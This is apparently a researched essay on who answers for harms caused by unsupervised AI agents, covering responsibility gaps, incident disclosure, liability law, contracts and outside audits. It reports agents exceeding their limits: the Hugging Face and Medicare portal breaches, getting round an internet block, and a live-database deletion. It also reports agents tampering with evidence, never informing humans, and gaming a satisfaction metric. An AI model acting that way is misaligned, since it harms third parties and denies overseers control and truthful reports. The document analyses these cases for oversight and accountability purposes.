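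Monitoring would have helped Lemkin least, because a deletion can take seconds and a person who is only watching will usually see it too late. He needed either an approval prompt before the deletion or an agent that could not access live data. Restricting access is more reliable, given how often people approve dangerous commands when prompted.

In these cases, an agent's access and isolation determined what it could damage, while supervision mostly determined how long the damage continued. A company that adds reviewers without reducing agents' access will therefore tend to have shorter incidents, but it may not have fewer of them.

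### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases don't show how often unsupervised agents cause harm. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were 6% of them, and the rest may have done nothing harmful. AISI gives an exact number of runs, but the models had their filters off and were instructed to hack. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software from its public products.

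Nobody publishes the number of ordinary tasks that agents finish without incident. A hundred reported deletions would be alarming in ten thousand jobs but reassuring in a billion. Successes go unreported because they aren't newsworthy, which makes agents look more dangerous than they are.

Undetected harm has the opposite effect. OpenAI's agents were noticed because they crashed a server and later took over cloud systems, and AISI's agents because they used an anonymity network. Agents that quietly copied a few files might not have been noticed. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

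The investigations also leave open how widely their findings apply. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation did not cover either question, or whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the breach "a major warning shot". That is a reasonable description of what the agents proved able to do together, but it is not a basis for estimating how likely a company's own coding agent is to delete a database.

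## Who answers for an act that no person approved

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody approved the attack. When a person does similar damage, the victims can ask that person for an explanation, blame them and sue them. When an agent does the damage, different people may have to explain it, take the blame and face the lawsuit, and sometimes nobody can.

### Accountability, blame and liability

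Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, either formal ones such as a fine or informal ones such as bad publicity. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if the forum imposes none. Publishing information isn't enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

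Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. Suppose the agent that repairs the export button overnight deletes a customer's records. The customer can demand an explanation from the company even if nobody there was careless. The company may have to pay even if the engineer who started the agent deserves no blame. The agent can write its own explanation, but it cannot be the one who faces consequences because it has little or nothing to lose.

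### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would create such gaps:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the user what the machine will do, so the user is responsible if it works as described and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
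3. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict or control a particular act.
4. Neither of them therefore deserves blame for that act, and nobody else does either.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a large loss. The elevator has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it. It learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer cannot remove the errors without removing the learning. Matthias doesn't think human supervision can close this responsibility gap, because people often use such machines where no expert is available or where events move too fast. He also thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic.

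Most coding agents don't learn in this sense, since the underlying model usually stays the same while they work. But an agent's actions depend on files, web pages and messages that nobody has read beforehand, so its user may be no better at predicting them.

The argument is weakest on how precisely someone has to foresee an act to deserve blame for it. A driver who races through a town cannot know whom she will hit, but she is to blame if she hits someone. Matthias rejects statistical foresight because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly is "not a guarantee against errors". That is true, but a person can be reckless without being certain that harm will follow. He also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. That concession covers much of what people would want to blame an AI company for. The argument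 is stronger when the risk was small, known and worth taking. Matthias compares such cases to accidents that are nobody's fault, where society shares the cost, for instance through insurance.

### When every choice was reasonable

The main objection to Matthias is that an agent acts unsupervised only because people arranged for it to. People chose its goal, gave it permissions and decided that no one would review its work. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum*, an article for the Association for Computing Machinery's newsletter AI Matters, that an agent's "decision" to delete a live system always results from human choices of this kind.

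The objection is harder to apply when each choice was reasonable. Suppose a manager asks an agent to report faults in outside software to its maintainers, with sample data that reproduce each fault. A security engineer lets the agent post to a public website because the maintainers take reports there. A team leader drops human review because the sample data come from a test database containing only invented customers. Later, a colleague copies real customer records into that database to investigate a fault in the export button. Company rules allow this because outsiders cannot reach the database. That night the agent posts 200 customers' addresses in a public fault report.

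Each of these four people contributed to the leak, but none knew enough to foresee it. If it was somebody's job to check how the agent's permissions fitted together, that person may be to blame. If it was nobody's job, the managers who let agents run unsupervised without such a check may be to blame. But if the company checked carefully every month and the colleague copied the records between two checks, the leak may be nobody's fault. The objection therefore makes the responsibility gap much smaller than Matthias suggests, but doesn't close it.

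In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible for it. Requiring many people to cooperate can restrain a power-holder, but it can also hide who is to blame afterwards. Bovens adds that people often leave before the rules they introduced take effect or turn out badly. The security engineer who let the agent post in public might have changed jobs by the time of the leak.

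Bovens describes four ways for a forum to handle this. It can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method, but the four decisions here were all reasonable, so it would find no culprit. It can hold any member responsible for what the whole organisation did, which would punish people who had nothing to do with the agent. It can call the chief executive to account and leave her to question her staff. Or it can treat the organisation itself as the actor. This last approach suits the leak best, because the company had all the relevant facts though no single employee did. The customers would get an explanation from somebody able to change the agent's permissions, even without a person to blame.

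### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people can also blame someone who had limited control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled a plane they could have saved. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them with little practice for that situation. A legal commentary published by Mondaq uses the same crash to warn about AI agents. It argues that when a system is right 99.7% of the time, colleagues may blame delays on a reviewer who keeps questioning it.

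Suppose an employee reviews 400 agent actions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Over a year of 220 working days, she will review 88,000 actions, about nine of them harmful. If she catches 80% of those, far more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, she will still approve about two, and the record will show her name next to both. If the company dismisses her and hires somebody equally careful, it can expect about two more harmful approvals the following year.

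Blame would be fair if the reviewer had ignored an obvious warning, or if she had time to investigate and didn't. An engineer reviewing one finished change may have that time. Companies can tell whether blame is fair by planting harmful actions among the real ones that reviewers check. If careful reviewers also miss them, punishing the reviewer will not help, and the company should change the job.

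Approval fatigue could be especially risky for doctors, lawyers and other regulated professionals. Mondaq points out that professionals who routinely defer to an agent may later struggle to show that they exercised independent judgement. They could then face professional consequences for trusting a tool their employer expected them to use.

Even when no one has to approve an agent's actions, a person can still become a crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions made by others. Amazon holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for any outage it causes. This at least makes clear who has to answer, but that person may be blamed for a model they did not choose or permissions they did not set.

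### The accountability vacuum

Medsker and Virmani combine several of these problems in what they call the accountability vacuum. It arises when AI systems' ability to take consequential actions outgrows society's means of attributing responsibility and remedying harm. They give three causes:

- No single actor controls every step that leads to the harm.
- Agents act faster than people can intervene.
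- Existing laws and ethical norms assume that people make decisions one after another, and fit poorly when several unpredictable systems act together.

Medsker and Virmani also blame the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without instructions at each step. For the philosopher Immanuel Kant, autonomy was a rational being's ability to give itself moral laws, and the basis of moral responsibility. A company that says its agent acted autonomously may be right in the engineers' sense, but it can leave the impression that no human decision needs explaining. Calling a system autonomous also obscures the work of people who label data, moderate content and correct the system's mistakes. Medsker and Virmani argue that these workers may face liability even though the company presents the system as working by itself.

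The article traces every failure to human decisions but also calls the failure "everyone's and no one's". Both claims can be true if people caused the harm but nobody can establish which people. Better records and clearer duties would help in that case, but not in a true responsibility gap, where no one is to blame.

Large organisations spread decisions across many people long before AI agents existed, and courts and parliaments learned to hold the organisation to account. "Accountability vacuum" is therefore probably too strong a term for much of this problem. An agent's speed makes its acts harder to prevent, but people can still demand an explanation afterwards. The larger obstacle may be that outsiders don't know there is anything to explain.

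### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. There it found a way to run its own instructions on the server without an account or password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

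The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August, Australian time. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office, which brought the total to about 92 days.

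OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, by email. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though EU law may.

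Companies may use this discretion differently from one incident to the next. OpenAI publicly discussed its agents' hijacking of a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had already complained after the Hugging Face breach that the public was "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI".

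At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers directly, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He conceded that neither reason was good enough. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and kept investigating. It had changed its practice by the hearing. The week before, it had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring.

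Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI's disclosure of the incident took "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). In November his government again called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

The consequences for OpenAI have been mostly informal. It made a public apology (SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026)) and faced criticism around the world. An Australian news report republished as Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and according to the report, OpenAI was not expected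 to face consequences for the breach. The government plans new laws, including a duty to report, but they would apply to later incidents. OpenAI has also said it is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing past runs for misconduct, but it chose to do this, and the review covers incidents worldwide.

Most parts of accountability, as Bovens defines it, were present. OpenAI explained itself to a forum that questioned and judged it, and bad publicity counts as a consequence. But at the start, OpenAI had no effective obligation to explain itself. A company that expects embarrassment but no penalty has a reason to keep quiet about a breach that nobody else has noticed, and the Australian case cannot show how often companies do so.

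The responsibility gap is little excuse for OpenAI. Nobody there could have predicted that an agent would break into this particular portal, but people at the company had chosen to run a model without its usual safeguards and with internet access. Around 26 May, more than three weeks earlier, an internal team had also seen agents in another test get online without permission. The people who started the Medicare research may not have known about this, so it may be unfair to blame them individually, but OpenAI as a company had been warned.

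### Appeals, reasons and officials

The Medicare agent copied statistics and made no decisions about individual people. Suppose instead that a government agency's AI agent rejects a benefit claim overnight. The clerk who answers the claimant's call can see the rejection but cannot explain it and may have no authority to reverse it. In most human bureaucracies, an official made the decision, and a supervisor or a court can question that official. When no person made the decision, an appeal is only useful if somebody has the authority and the time to decide the case afresh. Australia is still developing a framework for automated decisions in its federal agencies, according to its Attorney-General's Department.

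A record can also show what an agent did without showing why. Mondaq gives the example of an agent rated on customer satisfaction, which may learn to raise its scores by avoiding difficult conversations instead of solving customers' problems. Each conversation would look polite and complete in the record, and the company might take months to notice the pattern. By then the developer, the monitoring staff and the company could all point to reasonable choices, as in the leak of customers' addresses. Customers whose problems went unsolved might never learn about the pattern, and so never complain about it.

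Ministers already answer to parliament for many decisions they never saw. This works partly because they can question the people who made those decisions. If an agent made the decision, officials may know only what is in the record. A minister can still apologise or resign, but parliament may learn nothing that would prevent the next mistake. More could be learned in the Medicare case because people were involved. At a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which revealed who in Canberra knew about the breach and when.

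### Whether logs make agents easier to trace

Agents' conduct may be easier to trace than people's. A scaffold can record every command an agent runs, with the time and the result, while people forget, lie and make agreements without writing them down. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in records that were almost two months old, and could still tell from them that the agent had created and read back a small test file. Few investigators could reconstruct a break-in by a person in such detail. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts, which is more thorough than any company's search of its employees' past conduct could be. It told the Australian committee that it had found no similar breaches of the country's government websites.

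But such searches are expensive, and people cannot do them alone. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with AI models running on about 7,000 specialised chips. If the data were all plain text, it would fill roughly 50 billion long novels. These models may share blind spots with the agents they are investigating. Agents can also tamper with the evidence, as some did during the Hugging Face breach.

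Outsiders usually depend on the company for access, too. Anthropic's search reassures only people who trust Anthropic to have looked properly and reported what it found. Emails between employees also belong to their employer, but an employee can leak them or testify about them. METR found no agent involved in the Hugging Face breach that told a human about it.

Even complete and accurate logs would mainly help with disclosure. A log can establish that an agent posted 200 addresses, but a person or company would still have to justify letting it post without review and pay any fine. Logs would be more useful if companies also recorded the human decisions behind an agent's work, including who granted each permission, who removed a review and what they assumed when they did. In the address leak, such a record would show that the team leader dropped review because the test database contained only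 invented customers. If the colleague had been required to read that entry before copying in real records, she might have prevented the leak.

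## How law and contracts assign the cost of an agent's harm

If an agent posts customers' addresses in public, those customers may want compensation. They cannot get it from the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. Keith's *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (2026) quotes a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as saying, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists who might have to pay: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that packaged it, the business that gave it access and a task, or the employee who started it.

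### Agency, negligence and product liability

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The employer can avoid paying by showing that the employee was acting for their own purposes, which the law calls a "frolic". According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. A company therefore cannot use the frolic defense for harm done by its software.

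The same rule takes away the customer's easiest claim. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer was careful. Software has no legal duties to break, so the customer generally has to show that the company itself was at fault. A company could therefore owe less for an agent's mistake than for the same mistake by a clerk. Contracts are simpler because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an order placed by software can bind the company using it even if no person reviewed the order.

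A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, warns that this test works poorly when a system behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its user can foresee. Many US courts also refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, the kind agents most often cause.

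Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay if its product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. It is unsettled whether software counts as a product, and a defect is hard to define in a model that usually handles the same request well. The business using the model also affects the model's behavior by writing its instructions and choosing its permissions. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that this bill and another one Hawley backed would set back American AI and the economy.

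### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer had relied on incorrect information from the airline's chatbot about its discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to rule the same way.

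The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. The chatbot also only gave advice, which the customer then acted on, so the tribunal did not have to consider software that causes damage without anyone relying on what it says.

Later rulings on systems that act have mostly addressed questions other than who pays for damage. In March 2026 a US federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for Amazon's customers, as the former attorney Wu (2026) describes in a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal. That dispute was about access to Amazon's website. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has also been considering how computer-access laws apply to agents, according to Mondaq. It held in 2016 that a website can shut out another company's software even if users have shared their passwords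 with that company, so an agent may be trespassing even when it has its user's permission.

Two other cases went a little further towards holding companies liable. A federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells AI hiring tools, was the employers' agent and could be liable for discrimination. The agent in that argument is Workday, not its software. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. Neither court decided whether the company was liable.

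### California's ban on one defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

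The Californian statute bars a company from arguing in court that its agent acted alone, but it doesn't make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence or another ordinary claim, and defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument can reopen the responsibility gap, though the company would at least have to produce evidence for it.

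### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. When an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, it is hard to say that anyone intended the access. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody liable under existing law.

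The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that one clause of the act already has a recklessness standard. This may help prosecutors when a company has switched off safeguards or left a test connected to the internet. But that standard applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional, so a prosecutor would have to attribute the break-in to somebody at the company.

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

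| | Operator, who runs the agent | Developer, who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes damage or loss by hacking | Fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| Mental element | Knowingly runs an agent that causes the harm "recklessly" | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequence | Liability under the existing hacking law | Criminal and civil liability |

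The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to block an operator or developer that commits or attempts a hacking offence.

An agent has no state of mind that a court could call reckless, so it matters whose recklessness the bill refers to. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which is a more workable test. The standard for developers, "had reason to know", is closer to carelessness than to intent, which is a low bar for a crime. Participants in the panel that Keith covered warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be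 over whether its sandbox was a reasonable safeguard.

The bill is not law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October and was out of session until after the November elections. On 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if the bill passed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position also puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies to be liable for what they build, but prefers existing law to new rules. If Weil is right, existing law cannot do everything Bessent expects of it.

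Representative Lori Trahan has released a stricter draft that would impose strict liability, meaning developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Victims would not have to argue over what a careful developer would have done, but careful developers would have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented at a reasonable cost.

### What the contracts say

While these bills would shift costs towards developers, contracts shift them towards customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI developers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Anthropic's consumer terms, which took effect in October 2025, similarly make the user "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions". Its *K12 Terms*, for schools, make the customer responsible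 for all activity under its account.

According to Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses excludes liability for consequential losses (knock-on losses such as lost sales) and typically limits damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Developers have a reasonable argument for such terms. A business knows what its data are worth and which permissions it has granted, while the developer knows neither and may charge a few dollars for a task that puts millions at risk. But under these terms the business also pays for faults that only the developer could have fixed, since the business cannot inspect or retrain the model. The AI LEAD Act includes a title on "unconscionable" limits to liability. Companies could also divide the risk differently without a new law. Loyal Agents (2026), which compares providers' terms, notes that a company selling an agent built on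 another firm's model can accept duties to its customers that the model's developer does not.

### An agent deletes a client's records

Suppose a payroll company has an agent clear out old files overnight. The agent has permission to delete files and, without human approval, deletes a client's current records and their backup. Rebuilding them costs the client $400,000. The payroll company pays the model's developer $24,000 a year.

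| Rule | Client's claim against the payroll company | Client's claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong, if the company promised to keep the records safe | None, because they have no contract |
| Agency | The agent is the company's tool, so its independence is no excuse | Little help, because the developer was not using the tool |
| Negligence | Depends on whether the company should have restricted deletion or kept a separate backup | Depends on whether the developer should have foreseen and prevented such deletions |
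| Product liability | Unlikely, because the company sold a service | Possible, if the model counts as a product and had a defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, if passed | Unlikely, because the agent was allowed to use the files | Unlikely, for the same reason |

In a negligence case, a court has to decide which precautions were reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947: omitting a precaution is careless if its cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the chance of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose approving large deletions would take $2,000 of staff time a year, and the chance of losing the client's records in that year was 1%, though in practice both sides would be guessing at that figure. The expected loss is 0.01 × $400,000 = $4,000, so a company without an approval step looks careless. But if the person approving would catch only 40% of bad deletions, the step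 prevents just $1,600 of expected loss, less than the $2,000 it costs. The company could then argue that leaving out human approval was reasonable. It would have a harder time defending the missing backup, which might cost a few hundred dollars and doesn't depend on anybody's attention.

How much the developer pays depends partly on who sues it. If the client sues both companies and a court puts 25% of the fault on the developer, the developer's share is $100,000. The liability limit in the developer's terms doesn't apply to the client, who never agreed to them. But if the client recovers everything from the payroll company, and that company then sues the developer, the limit of one year's fees means the payroll company can recover at most $24,000. The exclusion of consequential losses might reduce that to nothing. The payroll company then bears at least $376,000, and if it goes bankrupt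 before paying the client, the client bears whatever the company cannot pay.

### Whether liability can replace the missing check

Liability provides sanctions that agents themselves don't face, because the companies behind them can lose money. Some proposals would also penalize the people in charge. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Florida's attorney general has sued Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI. Lawsuits also add an independent check, because victims seeking damages have a reason to uncover what a company would rather keep quiet.

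Courts award damages only after harm occurs, though the threat of damages can change what a company does beforehand. Courts can sometimes act earlier. Florida has asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Even if the request succeeds, the court would be deciding on the company's general conduct over weeks or months, and could not stop a particular deletion by an agent.

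Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers, to pause new registrations. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI has said it is investigating. Such clues may justify an inquiry, but a court would probably want the company's logs. As with the fines in the simulated market, the threat of damages weakens when harm goes unpunished. If victims can prove only one harm in four, damages would have to be four times the loss to keep the same deterrent effect.

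A company can also cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion could spend $5 million a year on better isolation to eliminate a one-in-1,000 annual chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The isolation would save society an expected $10 million a year, twice its cost. But the developer can lose no more than $1 billion, so it would expect to save only $1 million a year and has no financial reason to buy the isolation. Strict liability would not help, because the developer would owe the full $10 billion but could not pay it.

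Liability might encourage companies to add human approval that catches very little. If courts treat a person's signature as evidence of care, an approver who clicks through 400 requests a day gives the company an easy defence, and she may take the blame as well. Courts could avoid this by asking how many errors she catches when they are planted to test her. Likewise, a company that replaced weak human approval with tighter permissions should be able to use its test results to show that it was careful.

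Insurance can cover losses a company cannot pay. The panel that Keith covered discussed a proposal modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators of US nuclear plants to carry insurance and to share the cost of a large accident. An insurer that may have to pay for a breach has a reason to inspect a developer's isolation measures before any harm occurs. To set a price, though, it needs data on how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are, and there is little of either. The nuclear scheme also caps the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers would still bear part of the cost of a large enough accident.

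## Outside checks on the companies that build and run agents

Courts usually award damages only after an agent has done harm. To prevent it, somebody needs the authority to stop a company from running a risky test, releasing a model or leaving an agent unsupervised. Companies are in some ways easier to check than their agents, because they have money to lose and employees who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. But a check on a company can fail if the checker depends on the company, can't see what the company is doing or has no power to stop it, or if the company loses nothing by ignoring the checker.

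### When companies stop themselves

OpenAI halted or delayed its own work several times in 2026. It paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent in a training run got round a block on internet access in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

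These decisions had a real effect, because they delayed products that OpenAI wanted to sell. A company can also see its own systems better than outsiders can, and it can end a test within minutes. But OpenAI decides for itself when the danger has passed, and it can act only if its staff recognise the danger. They had the authority to end the ExploitGym test on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but they let it continue.

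In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped a written commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for this, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so a commitment to pause would matter most then.

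Anthropic still paused some work voluntarily after dropping the pledge. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise. Even the pledge had been what Madison called a parchment barrier, because Anthropic could rewrite it.

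### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and examine how it builds and uses its models. Anthropic had begun by 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

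The six can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

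Redactions can still matter a great deal. In METR's November report, for example, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning about how much AI contributed to the speed-up.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

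Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which weakens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should take this role while doing other significant business with the same laboratory. An evaluator with a large contract could lose it by publishing something that embarrasses the laboratory. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves.

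Six people also can't examine much. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and concludes that they cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week. If all six evaluators spent 40 hours a week reading them, at five minutes per transcript, they would read 2,880, or about 3%. They can learn more by choosing what to investigate, interviewing staff and testing whether Anthropic's monitors catch planted misconduct.

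METR cannot order Anthropic to stop a test or delay a release. If Anthropic ignores a warning, METR can publish it and leave customers, journalists and governments to react. That could embarrass the company, but it may come too late to prevent harm.

### The White House accord and annual audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

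- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

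The design somewhat resembles separation of powers, but every layer is inside the company or hired by it. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could therefore pick an undemanding auditor, who might test the controls only on easy cases. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and sees a giant loophole in the deal. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but that doesn't answer her question.

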